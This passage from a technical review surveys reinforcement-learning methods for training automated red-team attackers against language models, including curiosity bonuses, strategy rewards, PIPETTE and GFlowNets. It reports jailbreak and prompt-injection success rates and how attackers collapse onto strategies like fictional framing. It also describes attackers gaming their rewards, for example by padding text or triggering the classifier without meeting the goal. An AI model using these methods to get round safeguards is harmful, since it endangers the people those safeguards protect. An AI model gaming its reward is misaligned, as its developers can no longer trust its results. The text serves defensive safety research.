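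Tava's measurements follow this pattern. Between updates 9 and 14, the average advantage was 0.07 to 0.28 for attacks with the common opening and −0.01 to −0.07 for the others. From update 17, it was close to zero for attacks with the opening, and between updates 17 and 21 it was −0.12 to −0.18 for the rest. A developer would want to know about every attack that works half the time, but GRPO discourages these attacks once the attacker has a slightly better one.

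As the worked example suggested, one pattern can also take over without any edge in success. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derived a formula for this under GRPO with equally correct answers and no KL penalty. For two such answers, y₁ and y₂, the expected change in their relative probability after one update is

E[Δ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))] = η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

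where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage that correct answers share, and K is the number of tries. The larger one answer's lead, the faster that lead grows. In a small simulation, GRPO concentrated on one correct answer even when all of them started out equally probable.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for training with a KL penalty. Correct answers that start with higher probabilities are more likely to gain probability, and they gain disproportionately more. Both analyses concern reasoning models, where many answers can be equally correct. Tava's attackers could also gain by favoring attacks that succeeded more often, which may be why fictional and hypothetical framing led in all three earlier runs.

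Lone successes have a large effect early in training, as the worked example showed, but they can't explain the whole decline. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three. The attacks kept narrowing after this share had fallen. Early luck may still have influenced which pattern became dominant, but groups with many successes were enough to continue the narrowing.

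### The missing causal test

The central step in this explanation is that rewarding a successful attack makes similar attacks more probable in the next batch. Tava didn't measure this effect directly. Measuring it would require comparing the probabilities of a fixed set of attacks before and after each update.

An indirect check gave mixed results. If the explanation holds for broad strategies, a strategy that is overrepresented among successes should become more common in the next batch. The correlation between a strategy's overrepresentation and its growth in the next batch was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) but higher in the three new runs (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The weak results may mean that reinforcement acts on finer patterns, such as a particular opening, that the seven strategy labels can't capture, or that the explanation is incomplete.

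Several things could also explain why attacks that resemble earlier winners succeed more often. The target may have a real weakness to them, or the judge may too readily count the target's answers to them as harmful. All the runs used the same judge, and no person checked its decisions. If the judge was at fault, the attackers partly converged on its errors. Training could also contribute, because an attacker that writes the same kind of attack thousands of times may get better at it, and the pattern would then succeed more often partly because it had already become common.

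Tava proposes scoring the same attacks with a second judge and against another target to find the source of the advantage. Testing the reward explanation requires a different experiment, in which the reward also favors attacks that differ from one another. If ADR then rose while success stayed the same, changing the reward would have preserved variety without weakening the attacker.

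## Rewarding attacks for being different

If rewarding only success narrows an attacker's output, an obvious remedy is to also reward attacks for differing from one another. Researchers were trying this well before Tava measured the narrowing. The hard part has been deciding what counts as different, because the attacker tends to learn the easiest way to earn a bonus.

### A bonus for novelty

Hong and colleagues took the idea of curiosity from research on exploration, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Their 2024 method, curiosity-driven red teaming, uses PPO to maximize the average of

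R − β · KL + λ₀ · entropy + λ₁ · B_wording + λ₂ · B_meaning

B_wording is minus the Self-BLEU overlap between a new prompt and all the prompts the attacker has written so far in training. B_meaning is minus the new prompt's cosine similarity to those earlier prompts. The bonus for a prompt therefore shrinks as the attacker repeats it. Entropy alone doesn't have this effect, since an attacker that picks at random among a few old prompts has some entropy but finds nothing new. Jailbreak-R1's later variety reward is based only on comparisons between attempts in the same group, not with earlier prompts.

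The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and each comparison used three training runs. When the target was another GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the bonus made the prompts more varied and left the share of toxic answers about the same. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it increased both variety and toxicity, perhaps because effective prompts were harder to find and exploration helped more. Neither a different KL penalty nor more random sampling matched the bonus on both variety and toxicity. Rewarding varied answers from the target didn't either, because old prompts can produce varied answers.

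Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training, to give answers that a classifier labeled toxic. The published examples are odd. In one, the model tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model, and the classifier gives that answer a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty bonus can lead an attacker to new classifier errors as well as new weaknesses in the target.

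### Varied goals, then varied attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the problem in two. They first had a language model generate thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success, and then trained an attacker to pursue them. Because the goals already cover different subjects, the attacker only has to vary its approach.

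The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it earns more for differing from the most similar earlier attempt:

R_div = 1 − the highest similarity to any earlier attempt

Before measuring similarity, the full method removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, which leaves mainly the style of the attack. The reward multiplies the diversity term by the success score, so a novel attack that fails completely gets no reward. It also includes a length penalty, because the attacker had learned to look more diverse by adding arbitrary text. Length also affects ADR, but there longer attacks tend to look less varied.

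The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts at each goal and three training runs. Success means that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the target's answer. The last two columns give average cosine distances between attacks.

| Attacker | Success | Distance | Distance with the goal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
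| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training produced nearly identical attacks, and each addition made them somewhat more varied but modestly lowered their success rate. The curiosity result is less certain than the others because its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across the three runs. Its attacks also looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", even though the distance between them was four times that under ordinary training.

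However, the attacks often did not address their goals. Single attempts met the criterion written for their goal 15% of the time, and repeated attempts only 3%. The reward averaged this criterion with the moderation score, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score, which was easier. The most varied attackers therefore mostly found different ways to trigger the classifier, rather than ways to achieve the developer's goals.

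Prompt injection avoids this conflict because no general classifier exists for it and the criterion alone decides success. On this task, the attacker rewarded for style succeeded 35% of the time, about the same as the 32% for single attempts, and its distance with the goal removed was slightly higher (0.62 compared with 0.56). Rewarding overall difference instead raised the success rate to 42% but lowered the distance to 0.50.

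### Ten wordings, one strategy

Suppose an attacker writes ten attacks on the same request. Each one places the request in a different story, with different characters and hardly a phrase in common. A second attacker writes ten attacks that use ten different strategies. The average similarities that Song and colleagues measured for pairs of attacks, described earlier, give an estimate of how the two sets would score:

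| | Ten stories | Ten strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases | Almost none | Almost none |
| Average embedding distance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Number of strategies | 1 | 10 |
| Attacks that still work once the target resists fictional framing | 0 | 9 |

Self-BLEU barely separates the ten stories from the ten strategies. Embedding distance does only a little better, since the stories score 81% as high as the strategies. With the other embedding model and list of strategies that Song and colleagues tried, the figure falls as low as 71%. An attacker rewarded for distance can therefore get most of the bonus by inventing new stories, which is much easier than finding a second strategy that works.

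Entropy bonuses have the same weakness. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two methods of keeping entropy up during training. One acted only on the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker was expected to settle on a strategy. Both methods made token choices more varied, but manual inspection found no meaningful recovery in the variety of attacks. The paper concludes that the reward probably has to depend directly on strategy.

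### Rewarding strategy as well as content

CoFiBreak, which Song and colleagues released in October 2026, has separate rewards for strategy and content. Its attacker is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that writes a whole series of messages in advance. A language model labels each message with any of seven strategies. Let pᵢₖ be the share of attempt i's labels that belong to strategy k, and let p̄ₖ be the average of that share over the effective attempts in the group. The strategy reward is

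Rᵢ = −Σ pᵢₖ log p̄ₖ + α Σ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ

where the sums run over strategies and α is 0.3. The first term is large when an attempt uses strategies that are rare in its group. The second subtracts a little from attempts that mix many strategies.

The ten stories all use the same strategy, so each gets zero and the reward provides no signal. If one attempt switches to another strategy and also works, it gets −log 0.1, or 2.30, while the other nine each get 0.11. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 3 and −0.33, which CoFiBreak multiplies by 0.7 and adds to the advantages for success. The reward can spread a second strategy quickly, but only after the attacker comes across it.

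An attacker could satisfy this reward and still reuse the same persona or output format within each strategy, which the content reward discourages. It removes from each embedding the directions that identify the request, much as Beutel and colleagues had done, then rewards distance from the nearest attempt in the group and from similar attacks in recent training steps. The attacker receives both rewards together, and only for attempts that pass an effectiveness threshold.

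Song and colleagues counted each attacker's strategies using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies that was separate from the training reward. They compared attackers at equal numbers of successful attacks, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy. On HarmBench requests, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as *SEMA*, the strongest competing method, against GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

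The added variety didn't make the attacker weaker overall. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 53% of HarmBench requests against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 41% for the best rival, and on 35% against GPT-5 mini, compared with 23%. On AdvBench, *SEMA* did better against GPT-5 mini, at 27% to CoFiBreak's 20%. Fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against Claude and Gemini. An attacker that had settled on fiction would therefore have made Claude and Gemini look safer than they are.

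The size of the advantage may depend on how finely one divides strategies. Song and colleagues counted the strategies within single conversations, first using all 397 entries on the list and then merging similar ones step by step. With all 397 entries, CoFiBreak averaged 3.07 strategies per conversation, ahead of Xiong and colleagues' attacker at 2.91. With seven broad categories, CoFiBreak was slightly behind, at 1.87 to 1.90. The paper doesn't repeat the 1.6 to 2.0 comparison with merged categories.

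It also does not test how much the strategy reward contributed to that result. When the researchers removed each reward in turn, they measured embedding distance, not the number of strategies. Distance fell from 0.26 to 0.24 without the strategy reward and to 0.18 without the content reward. The content reward was bound to look more important on this measure because it rewards embedding distance.

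### When the bonus is too strong

A diversity bonus competes with success for influence over the attacker. Take one attack that works 60% of the time and has a novelty score of 0.1, and another that works 5% of the time and has a novelty score of 0.9. If the reward is success plus λ times novelty, the average rewards are:

| λ | Familiar attack | Novel attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
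| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.85 |

When the weight λ is above about 0.69, training favors an attack that almost never works. Further training would then produce more attacks like it, since strange text is easy to write and there is no limit to how much can be written. Hong and colleagues caution that the right weight may depend on the model and the task, although they used the same weights throughout their experiments.

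Giving the bonus only to successful attacks removes this particular failure. The two attacks would then get 0.66 and 0.095 at a λ of 1, and no value of λ would put the novel attack ahead. CoFiBreak's success rate dropped sharply when its threshold for the bonus was set to zero.

But a strong bonus can do harm even with a threshold. The diversity advantages of the successful attempts average zero, so rewarding an unusual success means penalizing the ordinary ones. Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, eight of them with the same strategy. With a yes-or-no reward, each success has an advantage of 0.33. The strategy reward then adds −0.35 times its weight to the advantage of each of the eight. At CoFiBreak's weight of 0.7, each ends up with a slightly positive advantage of 0.09. At a weight of 1.5, each ends up with −0.20, so training discourages all eight even though they succeeded.

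Song and colleagues found that the attacker succeeded less often as they raised all the diversity weights together. Given five tries at each of 30 requests, it succeeded on 100% of them with the strategy weight at 0.25, 93% at 0.7 and 73% at 1.5. In a separate test with the strategy weight fixed at 1, doubling one of the content weights cut its success rate with one try from 51% to 36%.

### What a fixed list leaves out

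CoFiBreak can reward only the seven strategies on its list. If an attacker invents another, the judge can either leave the attack unlabeled, which earns no strategy reward, or put it in the nearest category, where it may look like repetition. The judge left at most 1.2% of attempts unlabeled in the main run, but the list may still be incomplete, because categories such as "Framing, Authority & Emotional Pressure" are broad enough to cover many new methods.

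A longer list didn't solve the problem. With 20 strategies, one-try success rose from 67% to 71%, but embedding distance fell from 0.26 to 0.23. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list can't include strategies that emerge during training, and suggest grouping attacks automatically instead.

*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new strategies from a model's internal activity. For each strategy in a known set, it finds a vector that makes the model describe that strategy when added to the model's activations. It then extracts the main directions in which these vectors differ, combines those directions with random weights, and has the model describe the resulting strategy. A second model, trained with GRPO, turns the descriptions into attacks. This can produce strategies outside the original set, but each is a mixture of directions found in that set, so *STAR* may not find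 a strategy unrelated to any of the known ones.

### A dictionary rebuilt during training

PIPETTE, which He and colleagues released in November 2026, derives its strategies from the attacker's own successes. They had examined two prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and concluded that the diversity measures in both failed to prevent collapse. Wen and colleagues, who developed RL-Hammer, had reported that it earned diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

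PIPETTE first has a language model explain how each successful attack diverts the target from its user's task, without the details of that task. Two attacks that ask for different bank transfers can then have the same explanation. A method called sparse dictionary learning looks for a small set of strategies that can account for all the explanations:

minimize ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X is the embedding of one explanation, and each of the 32 columns of D represents a strategy. Γ holds how much of each strategy is needed to rebuild each explanation. The last term makes most of those amounts zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. An attack can therefore combine several strategies, which a single label would not allow.

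For a new attack, the program finds the five most relevant strategies in the dictionary, and a language model grades how fully they explain it. The grade, E, runs from 0 to 1. The coverage reward is

R_cov = success × (1 − E)

Once the dictionary contains fictional framing, all ten stories in the earlier example would get an E near 1 and almost no bonus. A working attack with an unfamiliar strategy might get an E of 0.25 and a bonus of 0.75.

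Every 25 training steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary from the explanations it has kept and those of new attacks that the old dictionary explained poorly. The collection of explanations grows, but the dictionary stays at 32 entries. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one unlisted strategy and repeat it forever. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies that the dictionary had dropped. The attacker writes 1,800 attacks between rebuilds, and it can still collect the bonus during that period by repeating a single new strategy.

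The reward also depends heavily on the grader. PIPETTE normalizes the coverage reward within each group, which can give a small difference the same weight as a large one, so a small grading error can count as much as a real discovery. CoFiBreak limits this effect by setting a minimum for the standard deviation. He and colleagues haven't checked PIPETTE's grader against human judgments.

To test coverage, the researchers built dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks and measured how well the dictionaries explained a separate set of published attacks. On Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. The collection of successful attacks only grows, so it can't lose strategies, and any fall must come from the measurement. The researchers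 suggest that repeated attacks came to dominate the dictionary and displaced the others.

### What repeated attacks teach a target

Developers train the target on successful attacks, and repetition makes that training less efficient. Suppose 95% of a collection uses one strategy and ten others share the remaining 5% equally. A training run that draws 1,800 attacks at random will include the common strategy about 1,710 times and each of the others about nine times. The target may learn to resist the common strategy early, and most of the remaining training will then use attacks it can already handle.

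*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026), a Help Net Security article summarizing the PIPETTE paper, reported that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks "came out easier to hijack" in three of four tests. The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 tasks, trained copies of the target on each resulting collection of attacks, and then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. Two of the three kept rewriting their injections for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

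| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3 4B, PISmith collected 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. "Easier to hijack" here means easier than an agent trained on the smaller collection. The paper doesn't give the same worst-case figure for the untrained models, so it doesn't show that training on repetitive attacks made an agent weaker than before.

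The pattern across the four tests also comes largely from one of them. With 40 tasks, each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. In the first row, the difference is 19 hijacked tasks to 11, but the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, and PISmith did better in one of those. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates describe known weak spots, not typical use.

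PIPETTE's results are better evidence that variety matters. It collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3 4B and 2,112 on Llama, and training on them gave the lowest rate in every row, so a large collection doesn't hurt if it covers enough strategies. But the three collections differed in size and sampling as well as coverage, and He and colleagues don't claim that low coverage fully explains the weaker defenses. A cleaner test would train the same target on collections of equal size that differed only in how many strategies they covered.

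A low hijacking rate can also mean that the agent has become less capable. With no attack present, Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before supervised training, but only 15% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16% after training on PISmith's. It still completed 30% after training on PIPETTE's attacks, and even so was the hardest of the three trained agents to hijack.

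## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, encourage diversity by changing the goal of training instead of adding a diversity bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average reward, whereas a GFlowNet is trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. Researchers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 and have used them for tasks such as designing molecules, where many good candidates are more useful than a single best one.

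Suppose an attacker can write only three attacks, with rewards of 5, 4 and 1. If it purely maximizes reward, it ends up using only the first. Sampling in proportion to reward lowers the average reward from 5 to 4.2, but the developer also sees the second attack, which is nearly as good. In theory, the solution to the KL-penalized objective from the worked example also spreads probability across the attacks. The table shows how often each ideal attacker would use each attack. The last two rows assume that all three start out equally probable.

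| Goal of training | Reward 5 | Reward 4 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional to reward | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0% |

The KL-penalized solution also samples outputs proportionally, but to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) instead of the reward. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) train a GFlowNet to sample in proportion to this quantity. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL-penalized objective but give extra reward to good outputs that are improbable under π₀, so that the ideal solution gives equal probability to all outputs above a chosen reward threshold.

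A GFlowNet can also concentrate on a few attacks if the developer sharpens its reward. Raising the three rewards to the tenth power changes the shares to 90%, 10% and almost nothing. Some sharpening is usually necessary for text, because weak prompts vastly outnumber good ones. If 100 attacks have a reward of 5 and a million have a reward of 0.01, plain proportional sampling would draw a weak one 95% of the time.

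### The balance condition

An attacker samples in proportion to reward if every possible prompt y satisfies

Z · π(y) = R(y)

Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. In the example it is 10. The word "flow" comes from picturing 10 units of water that leave a source and divide at each branch, so that 5, 4 and 1 units arrive at the three attacks. For text, each branch is a choice of token, and π(y) is the product of the token probabilities. *Trajectory balance*, the usual training loss, takes logarithms and squares the mismatch:

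L(y) = [log Z + Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log R(y)]²

The general version in *Trajectory balance* (2022) includes an extra term to account for objects that a model can assemble in several orders. A language model generates text in only one order, so the term disappears.

Nobody can score every possible prompt, so the standard method learns log Z as an extra number during training. A bad estimate can change the attacker's probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose the attacker uses the three attacks equally often. With the correct Z of 10, Z · π(y) is 3.33 for each, so training raises the probabilities of the attacks with rewards of 5 and 4 and lowers that of the attack with a reward of 1. If the estimate is 2, the product is 0.67 and training raises all three probabilities, including that of the weakest attack. If the estimate is 20, the product is 6.67 and training lowers all three,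 including that of the best attack. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) also warns that a wrong estimate can reverse the direction of an update.

When the current attacker generates the attacks, these errors cancel on average and only make the updates noisier. They don't cancel for attacks from other sources, and the ability to learn from those attacks is one of the main advantages of a GFlowNet. The balance condition applies to every prompt regardless of its origin, so the attacker can keep learning from a rare success it found thousands of steps ago, whereas PPO and GRPO are designed for recent samples.

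Without stored attacks, much of the difference from ordinary training disappears. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that on fresh samples, the balance loss and the KL-based objective produce the same average update and differ only in how they reduce noise. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNets, therefore remains prone to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tested FlowRL and GRPO on a grid with four equally good regions, and both ended up in a single region.

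GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this type of objective need not favor one region unless the model is too simple to represent them all. A language model is flexible enough in principle, so collapse is more likely to come from a sharply peaked reward or from the training process.

### Collecting attacks, then retraining

The first red-teaming GFlowNet came from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. Their attacker was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a supervised warm start on 3,003 example attacks. It chose its own subjects instead of working from a list of requests. The reward was

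R(y) = s(y)^(1/β) · π₀(y)^(1/γ)

Here s(y) is the average of the judge's scores for five answers from the target, and π₀(y) is the prompt's probability under the warm-started model. Including this probability rewards natural language. The researchers set β to 0.1, which raises the judge's score to the tenth power, and γ to 1.

About half of the training prompts were stored, and the current attacker generated the rest, often with its randomness turned up or down. Throughout this stage, the program saved every prompt that passed thresholds for both harmfulness and fluency. The researchers then discarded the trained attacker and fine-tuned the earlier, warm-started model on the saved prompts.

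The table compares attackers trained against Gemma 2B. Each figure is the share of 1,024 prompts that the judge counted as successful, averaged over five runs. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the novelty bonus comes from Hong and colleagues.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B (training target) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
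| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet stage, then retraining | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on the training target, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral but failed on the other nine models in the transfer test. The retrained attacker had some success on all ten. PPO with the novelty bonus found no attacks that worked on Gemma.

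The GFlowNet stage alone produced varied and successful attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly, two targets without safety training. Its success rate dropped sharply on safety-trained targets, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward had become too sparse. They also found that the balance between success and variety was very sensitive to β. Small values produced successful but repetitive attacks, while larger values produced varied attacks that failed.

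The fluency term made this balance harder to achieve. In one example, two grammatical prompts had nearly the same harmfulness score, but their log probabilities under the starting model were −26 and −83. With γ at 1, the first prompt's reward is about 6 × 10²⁴ times the second's, so an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would never write the second in practice. Retraining removes this imbalance because every saved prompt counts equally. It took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the GFlowNet stage against Llama 2 7B.

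The final attacker therefore imitates a collection of good attacks gathered by the GFlowNet, rather than sampling in proportion to reward. Against Llama 2 7B, the GFlowNet gathered 9,021 attacks, whereas PPO with the novelty bonus gathered none. PPO is a weak baseline, however. On Gemma, simply prompting GPT-2 with five examples produced attacks that succeeded 18.3% of the time, a higher rate than the GFlowNet stage achieved. Lee and colleagues didn't test retraining on attacks gathered by prompting.

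The researchers also reused the saved attacks to adapt the attacker to a new target. They rescored the attacks against that target and repeated only the retraining, which clearly improved success over using the old attacker unchanged.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, a small follow-up by Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), applied both stages to newer models, with Qwen3 1.7B attacking Gemma 3 4B. The success rate rose from 8% after the warm start to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. The study didn't separate the effects of the two stages or compare them with ordinary reinforcement learning.

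### Comparing attacks in pairs

Kwon, Baek and colleagues trace much of the trouble with red-teaming GFlowNets to the learned constant and to noisy rewards in *Stable-GFlowNet* (May 2026). The same attack can get different rewards because the target's answers vary, and the judge gives some gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3. In their tests, a GFlowNet with a learned constant succeeded 94% of the time but used a vocabulary of only 78 words, and its Self-BLEU was 0.98, close to the maximum.

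Their remedy is to compare two attacks, y₁ and y₂, and subtract one mismatch from the other:

[log Z + log π(y₁) − log R(y₁)] − [log Z + log π(y₂) − log R(y₂)] = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))

The constant cancels, so training, which minimizes the square of the right-hand side, only has to make the ratio of two attacks' probabilities match the ratio of their rewards. In the three-attack example, the first attack should be 1.25 times as probable as the second and 5 times as probable as the third. Only 50%, 40% and 10% satisfy both ratios and add up to 100%, so the ideal attacker is unchanged. Comparing every pair in a batch adds less than a millisecond to a training step of more than four seconds, because the models don't have to run again.

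Comparing two attacks combines the noise in both rewards, so Kwon and colleagues skip pairs whose rewards are too close. By default, they skip any pair in which the larger reward is less than about 1.65 times the smaller. The attacks with rewards of 5 and 4 would then never be compared directly. Comparing each with the third attack still fixes their relative probabilities, since ratios of 5 to 1 and 4 to 1 imply 5 to 4. Without the third attack, nothing would keep the attacker from dropping one of the other two. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to exclude such linking comparisons, the success rate held up but the number of different attacks fell considerably.

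They also replaced Lee and colleagues' fluency term with a cutoff. An attack loses its reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, but attacks that pass the cutoff earn nothing extra for being more predictable.

The main experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters as both attacker and target. Each method generated 1,024 attacks in each of three runs. To count unique attacks, the researchers grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity and counted the groups.

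| Attacker | Success | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1, as released | 7.4% | 75 |
| GFlowNet with learned constant | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many unique attacks as the older GFlowNet at about the same success rate. The comparison doesn't include a GFlowNet with Lee and colleagues' retraining stage, which made the largest difference in their results.

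The count also depends heavily on how often an attacker succeeds. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, nearly all of them unique, while Stable-GFlowNet had roughly seven successes for every unique attack. Average embedding distance was 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1 and 0.48 for Stable-GFlowNet. The GFlowNet attackers choose their own subjects, so some of the 134 groups may differ in subject but share a strategy. Violent crime was the most common category for every method.

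Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were more useful for defense than the older GFlowNet's. After the researchers trained the target to refuse the older GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they trained the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, the older GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time. The attackers stayed fixed in these tests, so the results don't show how the retrained target would fare against an attacker trained to break it.

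### Which changes mattered

Kwon and colleagues tested several ways to avoid learning the constant, all with the new fluency cutoff:

| Method | Unique attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constant | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch average | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairs | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairs, skipping close rewards | 121 | 92.2% |

Removing the learned constant clearly helped, but the researchers acknowledge that comparing pairs worked no better than estimating the constant from each batch. The squared difference averaged over all pairs in a batch is twice the variance, so the "pairs" and "batch average" versions both minimize the variance. The 8.5-point gap between their success rates is probably due to chance or implementation details.

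The benefit of skipping close rewards is also uncertain. Skipping them raised the number of unique attacks from 108 to 121, but the full method's results elsewhere in the paper range from 107 to an average of 134.

The fluency rule mattered at least as much as the constant. Without a rule, both the learned constant and the pairwise loss produced gibberish and no successful attacks. A fluency term like Lee and colleagues' yielded 14 unique attacks with the learned constant and 20 with the pairwise loss. The new cutoff raised these figures to 67 and 108.

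Bartoldson and colleagues had already replaced the learned constant with a batch estimate, mainly to spread the search over many machines. On a GPT-2 target, increasing the number of GPUs from 4 to 64 raised the success rate from 94.5% to 97.6% and the average embedding distance from 0.42 to 0.49. Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet stage reached a distance of 0.65 and a success rate of 96.6% on a single GPU, but took about four times as long as the largest parallel run.

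### Attacks that are never tried

Suppose the attacker never writes the attack with a reward of 4. It can then use the other two in 83% and 17% of its tries, in proportion to their rewards of 5 and 1. Every comparison it makes has zero loss, so the loss doesn't show that a strong attack is missing. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) state in *f-Trajectory Balance* that, in general, training on samples from another source leads to the right distribution only if those samples cover everything in it.

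A language model meets this condition in theory, but in practice it can only try a limited number of prompts. Lee and colleagues' attacker wrote roughly 320,000 new prompts in a run. If a strategy turned up once in a million prompts, the run would have about a 27% chance of producing it at least once. Storing attacks helps the attacker learn from a success only after it has found one.

Starting with zero reward remains a problem for the same reason. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every reward. If all attacks fail, their rewards are then equal, and the pairwise loss only pushes the attacker to make them equally probable. When the program skips pairs with close rewards, it skips all of these pairs and the attacker learns nothing. Active Attacks, a later GFlowNet method, pushes the attacker toward untried attacks by changing the target so that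 familiar ones stop working.

Even a perfect sampler might rarely use a strategy that it has found. The balance condition applies to individual texts, so a strategy's share of the output depends on how many successful wordings it has. If fictional framing works in 1,000 wordings and another strategy in 10, all with the same reward, the attacker will use fictional framing 100 times as often. If the judge wrongly scores a prompt as harmful, the attacker will also produce that prompt as often as a real success with the same reward.

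## Attackers trained against a target that keeps changing

Diversity bonuses and GFlowNets change the attacker's training goal. The developer can also change the target, by continuing to train it to resist the attacks already found. Repeating those attacks then stops earning reward, so the attacker has to find different ones.

Suppose an attacker uses strategy A in 98% of its tries and strategy B in 2%. A works 50% of the time and B 40%. The developer then trains the target until A works only 1% of the time. The attacker's overall success rate falls from about 50% to 1.8%. But B now accounts for 45% of the successes, up from less than 2%, so training the attacker against the new target will make B more common.

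This works only if the target changes early enough. If the attacker had already cut its use of B to once in 10,000 tries, B would account for only 0.4% of the remaining successes, and training would keep reinforcing A where it still worked.

The target can also improve too fast. Training against strategy A may make it more resistant to strategy B as well. If both strategies then work once in 1,000 tries, 98% of groups of 16 attacks contain no successes and give the attacker no signal. A target trained with GRPO also stops learning, because its rewards within a group are all the same when it resists every attack.

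### Four ways to update the target

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) retrain the target at intervals and start a new attacker each time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and target. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trains separate attacker and target models in turn. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues train one attacker together with several targets.

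| System | When the target changes | Attacker's reward | What the target learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Attacks | At intervals, over five rounds by default | Judge's probability of a harmful answer, plus fluency | Refusals of all attacks found so far |
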